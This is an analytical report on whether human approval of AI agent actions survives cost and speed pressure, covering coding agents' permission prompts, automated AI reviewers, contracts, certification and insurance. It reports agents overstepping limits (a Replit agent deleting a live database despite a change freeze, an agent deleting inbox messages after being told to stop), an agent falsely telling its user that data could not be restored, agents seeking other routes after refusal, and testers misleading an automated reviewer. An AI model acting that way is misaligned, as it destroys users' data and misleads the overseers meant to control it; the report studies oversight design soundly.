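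In one group of Yan's small experiment with real people, an AI model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants blocked 53.9 percent of the seven, no better than the people who reviewed all eighteen. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who see fewer requests will read them more carefully.

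Tiering also requires someone to know which actions are risky. Turan had three AI-simulated reviewers label the same 125 actions, and one labeled 87 of them safe while another labeled 45 safe. Buyers also can't work out their review costs from a vendor's average accuracy figure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent.

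Some vendors already build tiered safeguards into their products. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI designed Operator to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, require a person to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refuse some high-risk tasks.

A buyer that sets its own tiers will naturally rank actions by how much they could harm the buyer. Sending customers' details to the wrong address might harm the customers much more than the company, so the company could leave that action in the tier that needs no human review.

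### Whether other controls should replace approvals

Some security specialists want to rely much less on approvals. According to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands, and a reviewer can't keep up with that many. The alternatives are to limit what an agent can reach, make its actions reversible and monitor it for signs of trouble. SC Media reported that a speaker at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 endorsed "least agency" as a principle for securing agents. That principle adapts least privilege, an older rule that gives a user or program only the access it needs.

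The cost model supports much of this argument. If a company caps the agent's payments at $500, L falls to roughly that level, and a review that saved $3 with the original agent now saves 30 cents. The company could also let the agent pay only bank accounts already on file, or hold each payment for a day so that staff can cancel it. These controls cost little per action and work as well on the ten-thousandth action as on the first. They also don't depend on the agent following instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it deleted messages from her real inbox and kept going when she told it to stop.

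An agent that pays suppliers needs access to money, and it can do harm even within the limits on that access. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside their assigned workspace but did more there than anyone had asked. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that isolating an agent from other systems in a "sandbox" protects users only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

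*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that restoring a system can leave consequences outside it unrepaired. A company can recover a deleted file from a backup, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's bank details to a stranger. Monitoring detects this kind of harm only after it has begun.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers cannot list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so testing before deployment will miss some failures and people must judge the agent's actions as it works. They also warn that overseeing agents wears down the skills and attention that oversight needs, and they recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. A reviewer may have little basis for judging an action that nobody has seen before, but can at least refuse it or ask a colleague.

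The case for replacing approvals is therefore strong for routine, reversible work but weak for actions that nobody can undo. Security leaders quoted in IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) want task-specific permissions, monitoring and audit trails, but would keep human oversight for high-risk actions. Buyers may struggle to find that combination in a standard product. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only repeated prompts or an AI reviewer that users have little or no control over.

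### What the model leaves out

A company can underestimate L by overlooking rare, very large losses. Suppose one harmful action in 1,000 costs the buyer $5 million instead of $5,000. This doubles L. But at ten harmful actions a month, a $5 million loss happens only about once every eight years, so a company that estimates L from last year's records will probably miss it. A company may also give too little weight to a loss that would bankrupt it, since its creditors and customers would bear part of the damage. Insurance could put a price on such losses, if insurers will cover them.

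L includes damage to the buyer's reputation, which is hard to estimate in advance. The risk of this damage can also make the buyer care about harm to outsiders, as the boycotts Vandenbergh described did for retailers, but only if outsiders find out what happened and who was responsible.

The model also treats every error as separate. If an agent misreads one supplier's new invoice format, it may make the same mistake 200 times in a month. A reviewer who spots the first mistake can prevent the rest, which makes review more valuable than the formula implies, but one who finds it plausible will probably approve them all. A forged invoice good enough to fool the agent may also fool the reviewer, so a catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes would overstate how often reviewers catch fraud.

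A reviewer who sees one action at a time may lack the information needed to judge it, because several permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues. For example, an agent could stay under a $500 payment cap by splitting one bad payment into ten. Refusing an action may not prevent the harm either. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way when a user denies a request, so a reviewer may have to stop the same thing several times.

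Finally, the cost of delay depends on competitors. Waiting a day for approval costs a company little when its competitors also wait a day, but the company may lose customers once rivals let their agents act immediately. With the original agent, each review saves the buyer $3. If competition raised the cost of a review from $1 to $4, the buyer would drop the step even though the agent was no safer and the reviewer no worse. Competitors that still required approval would then have more reason to drop it too.

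## Coding agents: permission prompts and code review under pressure for speed

Software developers adopted AI agents earlier and more heavily than most other workers, so their habits are some of the best evidence of what happens to approval steps when speed matters. A coding agent writes and changes software, runs commands on the developer's computer and can sometimes access a company's live systems.

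### How a coding agent asks permission

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's March 2026 product announcement. The developer could allow the command, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind.

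By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can read files, edit inside a chosen folder and run local commands in a sandbox without asking. It needs approval for anything outside those limits, such as most internet connections. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by agents working inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted a person for approval.

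Organisations can override individual developers' choices. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), administrators can set a default for the whole company, switch off automated approval, or list actions that the agent may never take in that mode even when a user asks. Switching a mode off is a stronger control than setting a default, because a default only sets the mode in which a session starts and the developer may be able to change it later. OpenAI lets each company customise the policy that its automated reviewer applies.

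Most software teams also have a later check, code review. The developer or the agent submits a set of changes, known as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before the changes go into the shared code. Review catches faults in the software, but it doesn't reveal harm the agent did while working, such as deleting a database.

### Automated reviewers take over most approvals

In 2026 both companies offered to hand most approvals to a second AI model. Anthropic released its version, auto mode, in March as an option that needed an administrator's permission, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported. The agent can read files and edit its project without review. A separate model checks nearly everything else with a quick filter, then examines whatever the filter flags more carefully. This model receives the user's messages and the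 agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent has to try another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the decision goes to a person.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in early tests, the automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request hasn't clearly permitted it to overwrite the code's history. The reviewer estimates what a person would allow instead of waiting for that person to decide.

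OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, in April. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 would have gone to a person, and Auto-review approved 713 of them. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in three. Trębacz and colleagues report that stops for human approval fell roughly 200-fold overall. They also warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands and that it doesn't guarantee security.

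On 14 August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. A Team-plan company that relied on the old default would have lost its approval step that day unless an administrator or the developers had chosen a setting. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, and in October Anthropic promised to email their administrators before changing their default. Anthropic also stopped charging individual and Team customers for the automated reviewer's computing, so the automated check became free while a human check still took a developer's time.

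### What the usage figures count

The two companies have published several figures on approvals, which measure different things.

| What the figure counts | Value | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code permission requests that users approved | 93% | around March 2026 |
| The same | 97% | August 2026 |
| Plans proposed by Claude Code that users rejected | 39% | August 2026 |
| Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval, new users | about 20% | February 2026 |
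| The same, users with about 750 sessions or more | over 40% | February 2026 |
| Interactive Claude Code sessions that began with prompts off | 25% | August 2026 |
| Codex requests to leave the sandbox that the automated reviewer approved | 99.1% | April 2026 |

Anthropic gave no sample size or period for the 93 and 97 percent figures. The rise might mean that users became less careful, that the agent improved, or that different actions triggered the requests.

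The figures for full automatic approval come from Anthropic's February study of how much freedom people give its agent. The study, reprinted in The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), counted sessions that ran without any manual approval among people who signed up after 19 September 2025. jc-aiwiki, a site with notes on the study, defines new users as those with fewer than 50 sessions. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day, so the experienced group consists of very heavy users, who may have differed from other people from the start.

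### Fatigue, justified trust or a different way of supervising

A 97 percent approval rate isn't enough to tell whether people have stopped reading, because careful people would also approve most requests if their agents rarely proposed anything bad. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1 percent of real requests and refused 90.3 percent of the artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. Detecting fatigue requires measuring how many dangerous requests people stop.

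Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. While they worked on coding tasks in a test environment, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6 percent) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

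That is far below the 40 to 60 percent that reviewers caught in the smaller experiments by Yan and others, where bad actions were common. It is also below the 20 percent at which checking every action paid off for the buyer in the cost model's first example. The testers had less at stake than developers working on their own company's code, who might do better. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline during sessions, since the stakes didn't change. However, the people who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated reviewer the default.

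Some of the loosening could reflect justified trust. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", meaning its models could handle more independence than people give them. But developers with good reason to trust an agent would presumably grant it narrow permissions, such as letting it run tests but not delete files. Many of the permissions were much broader. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic counted 5 percent who allowed any command and another 43 percent whose rules had nearly the same effect. Some of these people may work on isolated machines where a mistake does little damage, but the figures don't separate them out.

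Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. The comparison is weak evidence that auto mode is safer, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. It does show that some seriously harmful actions went ahead even though users had the chance to refuse them.

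Experienced users may instead have moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong ("on the loop"). The February study gives some support for this. The rate at which users interrupted the agent rose with experience from 5 percent to about 9 percent, according to jc-aiwiki's notes, even as automatic approval doubled.

In the February study, the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, which is short enough for a person to watch easily. Anthropic now promotes auto mode for tasks that last hours. One of its customers, Nuro, uses it to run research agents overnight and reviews the results in the morning, so anyone is unlikely to interrupt the agents while they work.

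The evidence of fatigue is strongest for requests to approve single commands. People seem to engage more when requests are rarer and broader, since they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. Many of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than safety concerns, but the users who made them had read the plan.

### Code review is under pressure too

If people stop approving commands, the pull request may be the last point where someone looks at the agent's work. Engineers at Adobe, another auto mode customer, receive finished pull requests from an agent that builds and checks web pages. Reviewing pull requests takes less attention than answering constant prompts, and a team can usually undo a bad change to its code.

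AI now reviews code as well. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that the company's Copilot assistant does more than one in five code reviews on its platform, where much of the world's software is developed. At OpenAI, an AI model reviews every internal pull request. An automated review can be an extra check, so its use alone does not show that people have stopped reading the code.

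There is little evidence on the quality of faster review. Vaughan (2026), who writes a blog about Codex, describes a study in which Zhong, Noei, Adams and Zou tracked 1.02 million pull requests in 207 GitHub projects from May 2022 to February 2026. According to his summary, AI-assisted review was faster, but that did not automatically make it better. In another post, Vaughan (2026) cites data from Raida and Hou showing that an agent's output is seldom reviewed by more than one developer.

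A high merge rate doesn't necessarily mean that people approved the code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, which tracks agents' visible activity on GitHub, found that 91.5 percent of Claude Code's pull requests were merged into the shared code. It cautions that where few of an agent's pull requests get a review, a high rate means that the agent merged its own work. Some of these projects may have only one developer and no rule requiring review. The pattern could be quite different in companies' private code, which outsiders can't see.

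### When failures brought checks back

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Fortune (2025) reported that he had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent went ahead anyway, wiping records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

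Lemkin had instructed the agent to get approval, but nothing in the system enforced this. In its own account, SaaStr mostly blamed the agent's direct access to the live database while it was still building the app. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate the development database from the live one, make restoring data easier, and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. After the separation, developers had to move changes into the live database by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

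Less than two months after the deletion, Replit (2025) launched a version of the agent that could work on its own for up to 200 minutes, but the company has kept the barrier around live data. In its current documentation, Replit states that the agent cannot modify the live database. When a user publishes a new version of an app, the system flags database changes that could destroy data, lets the user try them on a copy, and applies them only after the user approves. The user may have no software training and may not understand the warning, but the agent can no longer skip the approval step by ignoring an instruction.

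Amazon's case is much less clear. In March 2026 its shopping site had four severe incidents in a week, one of which locked customers out of checkout for six hours. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. In a statement on its website, Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools false. It said AI-written code had caused none of the incidents, and it attributed one to an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

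Internal documents complicate this account. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times, which saw two versions of a briefing for the meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. Treadwell wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail site. The HR Digest, drawing on CNBC, quotes him calling these measures "temporary safety practices", with more durable safeguards, some automated, to follow.

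The report of a senior sign-off rule therefore remains disputed. Treadwell's note suggests that Amazon added some extra check, but only as a stopgap until software could replace it. The company had been more open about a December 2025 outage at its cloud business, AWS. It denied that an AI agent was at fault and blamed an engineer's overly broad access rights, but The Stack reports that it then introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". Amazon did not explain who counts as a peer, and outsiders cannot tell whether engineers still follow the rule or how carefully they review.

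### What companies say they will allow

Surveys by the technology news outlet VentureBeat suggest that other companies also became cautious in 2026. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports responses to a question about letting agents change live systems with automated tests but no human review. In July, 75 percent of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already allowed this for some changes or were working towards it within a year. That share fell to 56 percent in August, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

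The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations with such agents. Even in a random sample of that size, the 56 percent figure would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. Plumb does not give the size of the July sample. The two surveys drew on separate groups of self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members, so they didn't track the same companies. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 53 percent of the August group and 44 percent of the July one. That difference doesn't explain the drop, because the figure among decision-makers alone fell from 88 to 61 percent.

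The July figure may have been unusually high. In a June survey of 157 organisations, about two-thirds allowed or planned unreviewed changes, according to a VentureBeat article reprinted by Machine Learning Times. A fall from two-thirds to 56 percent would be much less striking.

The headline figure also combines practice with plans. In August, 32 percent of organisations with agents already allowed some unreviewed changes, and 24 percent were only building towards it. Companies can become more cautious in their plans without restoring any checks. The share that expected human review to grow more than any other area of reliability spending barely changed, from 31 percent in July to 30 percent in August.

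Failures don't always lead companies to restore checks. In August, 61 percent of respondents whose organisations test agents before release reported that an agent or AI feature had passed those tests in the past year and then failed a customer. Yet according to a summary of VentureBeat's July report, *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, companies misled by a test in this way were the most likely to remove people from the process. This may be because companies that automate the most have had the most chances to run into such failures. But a bad experience evidently didn't stop them, and the Replit case may be exceptional because the failure was so public.

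### Whether company rules bind developers

Vendors rather than buyers set most of these checks at first, and the checks took up developers' time and interrupted their work. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25 percent more pull requests. Auto mode may attract keen users who were already more productive, but the figure still gives managers a reason to drop manual approval.

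Developers easily got around the vendors' defaults. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had at some point turned off the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Gusto, a customer that makes payroll software, adopted auto mode because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. Even at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users had given Codex overly broad permissions.

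Employers could see this if they looked. OpenAI found the broad permissions in its own internal traffic, and Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI’s Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions* describes how the company logs approval decisions for audit. None of these companies reports punishing anyone for skipping approvals or cites a law as the reason for requiring them. Gusto and OpenAI gave their engineers an automated check that interrupted them less.

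Central settings seem to bind people better. Garner Health, a health technology company, used administrator controls to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. An organisation could use the same controls to keep manual approval. None of the customers that Anthropic presents did so, but that is unsurprising in an article promoting auto mode.

Approval of each command was the first check to go. Most of the remaining approvals are rare and cover actions that could do lasting damage. Replit's barrier around live data has lasted more than a year, even though the company soon let its agent work for much longer on its own. The barrier adds little work for users, because they publish an app far less often than an agent runs a command, and it protects data they care about. Codex still prompts the user directly before it operates other apps on the computer. Anthropic still recommends that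 people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but a developer in a hurry can ignore that advice unless an employer enforces it.

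## Company contracts for AI agents: approval clauses, certificates and insurance

A company that buys an AI agent can state in the contract which actions must wait for a person's approval and who pays if the agent goes ahead without it. Most contracts for agents probably do neither. *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), an article by the US law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that vendors still sell most agents on standard software subscription terms. The vendor typically promises only that the service will be available, and takes on very little risk for how well the agent performs. It can usually audit the customer's compliance with the licence, but the customer gets no right to audit the vendor's system.

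These terms made some sense for chatbots, because a user can read an answer before acting on it. An agent may pay a supplier before anyone reviews the payment. The buyer then bears any loss, which gives it a good reason to keep approvals. But the vendor has little reason to make the approval step work well, and the buyer has few ways to check whether it does.

### Writing an agent's authority into the contract

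*Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026), by another law firm, Mayer Brown, proposes borrowing terms from outsourcing contracts. When a company hires an outside firm to answer customers' calls, the contract can state what that firm's staff may decide. A contract for an agent would likewise contain a "delegation of authority" that lists what the agent may and may not do. In Mayer Brown's example, the agent can offer a customer a service visit but not a refund. The contract would also contain "policy guardrails" that set out how the agent must work, including when it must stop and ask a person.

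The vendor would warrant that the agent stays within these limits and would keep logs of its decisions for the buyer to audit. If an invoice agent paid a new supplier without the required approval, the vendor would have broken the contract. Under ordinary software terms, the buyer would probably have no claim.

Mayer Brown expects vendors to give this warranty more readily when the limits are precise. That seems right, since precise limits are easier to test. The proposal also works better when the vendor builds the agent for one job, because the vendor then controls most of what the agent does. If the buyer's own staff build the agent with a general-purpose tool, the vendor will reasonably refuse to take responsibility for their choices.

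The contract also needs to cover changes after signing, when Sanchez-Graells expects approval requirements to weaken. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) covers contracts with integrators, the consultants and technology firms that install agents for a company. It describes a joint process for material changes to an agent's permissions and to the rules for referring decisions to people. The process should also identify who can suspend the agent or require more human review. A buyer with such a clause could object if the integrator quietly raised the amount above which payments need approval, but the clause wouldn't help if the buyer's own managers wanted the change.

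All of this is advice from lawyers. Mayer Brown sees contracts moving towards terms like those in outsourcing deals, but neither firm reports how many contracts contain an approval trigger or whether any buyer has enforced one.

### Who pays for a wrong action

Mayer Brown suggests that buyers ask the vendor to cover third-party claims when the agent breaks the agreed limits. To make this acceptable to vendors, it also suggests exceptions, including one for actions that the agent referred to the buyer and the buyer's reviewer approved. Under these terms, if an agent sent customers' bank details to a stranger without asking for the required approval, the vendor would pay the resulting claims, but the buyer would pay them if its reviewer had approved the action.

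This gives the vendor a strong reason to make the agent stop and ask for approval. It also makes the vendor responsible for some of the harm to outsiders that a buyer might otherwise ignore, if the outsiders find out and make a claim. But the vendor escapes liability whether or not the reviewer reads the request, so it also has a reason to make the agent ask too often.

If the vendor went beyond Mayer Brown's proposal and covered every loss from actions that nobody had approved, the buyer could save money by ending reviews. In the earlier cost model, the original agent took ten harmful actions a month, each costing $5,000. Without review, the vendor would pay $50,000 a month and the buyer nothing. If the buyer reviewed every action and stopped six of the ten, it would spend $10,000 on review and bear $20,000 in losses from the four that its reviewer approved. Ending reviews would therefore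 save the buyer $30,000 a month, even though reviews save the two companies a combined $20,000. The vendor could fix this by charging less to customers that review, if its fee is large enough to allow that.

If an inattentive reviewer stopped only one harmful action in ten, the vendor would still pay nothing, while the buyer's losses would rise to $45,000. Such a liability clause therefore does much more to keep the approval step in the product than to keep reviews careful.

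Liability caps weaken the vendor's incentive further. Mayer Brown notes that contracts with integrators often cap liability at an amount based on the fees, which may be small compared with the damage an agent can do. For example, a cap equal to a year's fees of $50,000 would cover less than 4 percent of Coupa's average payment batch of $1.4 million.

Mayer Brown recommends, as a general principle, that whoever controls a decision should bear more of the risk. It acknowledges that this will often be hard to apply, because an agent's behaviour may depend on the buyer's data, another company's model and how staff use the system. An approval record would resolve part of this difficulty by showing who allowed a particular action.

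### Prices that reward fewer approvals

A vendor that charges per completed task may lose money when its agent waits for approval, while one that charges per user earns the same fee either way. Suppose a vendor earns $2 for each invoice its agent handles without human help, and 500 of 10,000 monthly invoices need approval. The vendor gives up $1,000 a month. Most of that loss disappears if the contract also pays for invoices that a person approved, so a buyer that wants approvals has reason to look closely at how the contract defines a completed task.

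Performance targets can have the same effect. Mayer Brown lists the "human-handoff rate", or how often the agent passes work to a person, as one measure for integration contracts. The rate may fall because the agent has become more capable, but an integrator could also lower it by removing approvals.

Mayer Brown also gives an example of a speed bonus. If each second cut from the average time a process takes is worth $100 a month to the company, the contract could pay the integrator $50 a month for each second saved. On those terms, removing an approval step that adds a minute to the average would earn the integrator $3,000 a month. The bonus formula doesn't count the mistakes that the reviewer would have caught. The firm lists error reduction as another possible target, and a buyer would need a target like that to balance the bonus.

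Buyers that expect to cut staff have their own reason to resent approvals. In the cost model, each review cost $1, which paid for 80 seconds of a reviewer's time. At that pace, 10,000 reviews a month take about 222 hours, well over one full-time job. A company that bought the agent to replace two clerks would lose most of the expected saving. Reviewing only the riskiest 500 actions would take about 11 hours. Faegre Drinker advises buyers to include review time when they calculate the return on an agent. Buyers that do this before signing are less likely to be surprised by the reviewers' wages and cut them later.

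### What companies say they require

Most companies with an AI policy say they require some human approval. Gillespie (2026), in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, reports a July survey for Zapier, which sells automation software with a built-in approval feature. The 518 respondents were US directors, vice presidents and senior executives. Of these, 26 percent said people at their company approve every AI action they feasibly can, 29 percent said people approve most actions, and 30 percent said people step in only for high-stakes ones. The other 15 percent reported no human approval.

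These figures probably overstate how common approval is. The survey included only companies with at least 100 employees and a written AI policy, and companies without a policy presumably require approval less often. It also asked about AI-powered work in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of a person who edits a chatbot's draft rather than an agent that waits for permission. Nobody checked the answers against the companies' settings or logs. According to the headline of a related Zapier article, 79 percent of executives say employees work around their AI policies.

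Sixty-six percent of companies based their approval policies on regulatory or compliance requirements, 52 percent considered whether an action could be undone, and 49 percent set thresholds by dollar value or business impact. The law therefore seems to influence many private approval policies even where it doesn't require approval of a specific action.

Sixty percent of the executives would also accept AI approving a budget item under $1,000 without telling them first. Gillespie writes that most executives want a person involved once AI affects the budget, but this figure suggests otherwise, at least for small amounts.

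Of all the executives surveyed, 38 percent said their company had suffered after using AI without human review. Yet executives whose companies had had AI-related problems were more likely to think their workplace had too much oversight (49 percent, compared with 9 percent elsewhere). Gillespie suggests that reviewers at these companies may approve work they have no time to check, or that companies which watch AI closely notice more problems. Another possibility is that companies that use AI the most have both more failures and more approval requests to complain about. The survey can't show which of these explanations are correct.

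Like the VentureBeat surveys of software teams, Zapier's data shows what people in charge say about their companies. It doesn't show how often reviewers refuse an action, so it can't establish whether the approvals work.

### What the AIUC-1 certificate covers

A buyer that can't inspect an agent might rely on someone who has. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, wants to provide that service by combining insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of Anthropic. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, covers security, safety, reliability and other risks.

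None of the 49 controls in the January 2026 version of AIUC-1, as summarised in LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, requires a person to approve an action in advance. One control calls for a system that flags high-risk outputs for human review, and another calls for ways to let people intervene in real time. A third calls for safeguards against unauthorised actions, which outside testers must check at least every three months.

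In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC confirms that advance approval is optional. It gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The safeguards include limits on which tools the agent can use and on the size of transactions, but human approval of sensitive actions is a "supplemental control" that applies only "where selected". A vendor could therefore hold the certificate for an agent that never needs human approval before it acts.

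That isn't necessarily a flaw, since spending limits can be a better safeguard than a tired reviewer. But a buyer that wants approvals needs to ask whether the vendor chose them as a control, and check that its own settings match the ones the auditor examined. AIUC addresses the second point in its submission, recommending that financial institutions reassess an agent when someone changes its approval thresholds or human oversight arrangements.

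Schellman was the first audit firm AIUC accredited to assess agents against the standard, and BSI also offers the certificate, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page. The auditors collect evidence and write the reports, while AIUC runs the technical tests. Zeltser criticises this arrangement in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies before 2008, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave some of them inflated ratings.

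AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses, because AIUC insures those agents. This answer is reasonable when a vendor buys the insurance. But Drata, which sells compliance software, describes the standard as voluntary in *New Framework Support* (2026) and says the insurance "can be paired" with it. If a vendor takes only the certificate, AIUC risks its reputation but doesn't pay the claims.

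Most companies that advertise the certificate are sellers. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026) shows that UiPath, which makes automation software, has been in the public registry since February. Intercom, which sells customer service software, and the voice AI company ElevenLabs also promote their certificates. Evidence that particular buyers insist on the certificate is much harder to find. Zeltser writes that requests from buyers would be the clearest reason for a vendor to get certified, then gives reasons to do it without them.

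### What insurers exclude and ask about

An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to care whether a person approves the agent's actions. In Vandenbergh's oil tanker example, insurers similarly helped enforce equipment rules. So far, though, many insurers seem more concerned with deciding which AI losses not to cover.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), they let an insurer exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI from a company's general liability policy. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, cites an insurance marketplace that found 2,369 state-level records of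 such exclusions in force by the end of July. The records are insurers' filings with state regulators, so the count doesn't measure how many customers' policies contain the exclusion.

The ISO wording makes no exception for human approval. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that covers any machine-learning system that can create content and doesn't mention approval. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for other types of policy, including those that cover directors and professional errors. The exclusion extends to a company's own policies and procedures on AI, so even a company with a careful approval rule would lose cover.

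An exclusion leaves the buyer with more of the loss from a harmful action, which makes review more worthwhile in the cost model. The effect for an invoice agent is probably small, because paying a fraudster causes neither injury nor property damage.

Cyber insurance is more relevant to agents, and insurers have mostly kept AI within it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers are generally clarifying how existing wording applies. But most cyber policies are written for security events, such as break-ins, and an agent can cause a loss using access the company gave it. Some in the industry are discussing exclusions for costly decisions by an agent that works as designed. A wrong payment by an invoice agent could therefore go uncovered.

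A few insurers sell separate cover. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, reports one such policy for small and medium-sized businesses in November. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes dedicated AI cover as at an early stage and not widely adopted. Insurers that offer it may not want approvals either. Phil Dawson, head of AI policy at the specialist insurer Armilla, says companies use advanced AI "to substantially replace human assistance and oversight in decisions" (quoted by TPI Media Group). An insurer with that view might charge more to cover an agent that acts alone, rather than require a person to approve its actions.

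There is only weak evidence that insurers make human approval a condition of cover. An anonymous website, Insure Your Agent, describes exclusions for losses from actions that no person approved at the time. If insurers widely used such wording, a company that skipped approvals would risk losing its cover, a much stronger penalty than any in the coding cases. But none of the exclusions that Insurance Journal and Fenwick describe depends on approval. The law firm Lathrop GPM advises companies to strengthen human approval as insurers look more closely at AI, and the insurer Chubb, in *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, advises buyers to document how they govern AI, but neither recommendation makes an approval step a condition of cover.

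Insurers also depend heavily on what applicants say about themselves. *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (Hinton, 2026) covers a survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders at large organisations, sponsored by the security company RSA. Of those extremely confident that they could find every AI agent in their organisation, 49 percent reported a security incident involving an agent, compared with 17 percent of the least confident. RSA's report acknowledges that some companies may have become confident because they had invested in security after an incident. Even then, an insurer that offered lower prices to confident applicants would be favouring the group with more past incidents. RSA's chief executive wants insurers to ask for evidence instead of ratings, although his company sells security products.

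### Whether buyers have changed the products

Vendors have built approval features, perhaps partly because buyers asked for them. OpenAI lets developers make an agent pause before a sensitive action, such as cancelling a customer's order. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a test feature that applies a company's rules according to the user's role and whether a tool reads, writes or deletes. Central rules like these seemed to bind developers best. But a vendor may add an approval feature to reassure buyers who never turn it on. AI SDK's *Tool Approvals* documents a toolkit in which an agent's tools run automatically unless the developer requires approval.

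There is more direct evidence that demand produces paperwork. Insurers collect self-assessments, and public agencies collect vendors' FactSheets with the performance figures missing. AIUC-1 goes further because someone outside the vendor tries to make the agent misbehave. But its tests apply to the vendor's agent and don't check whether the buyer's staff read what they approve.

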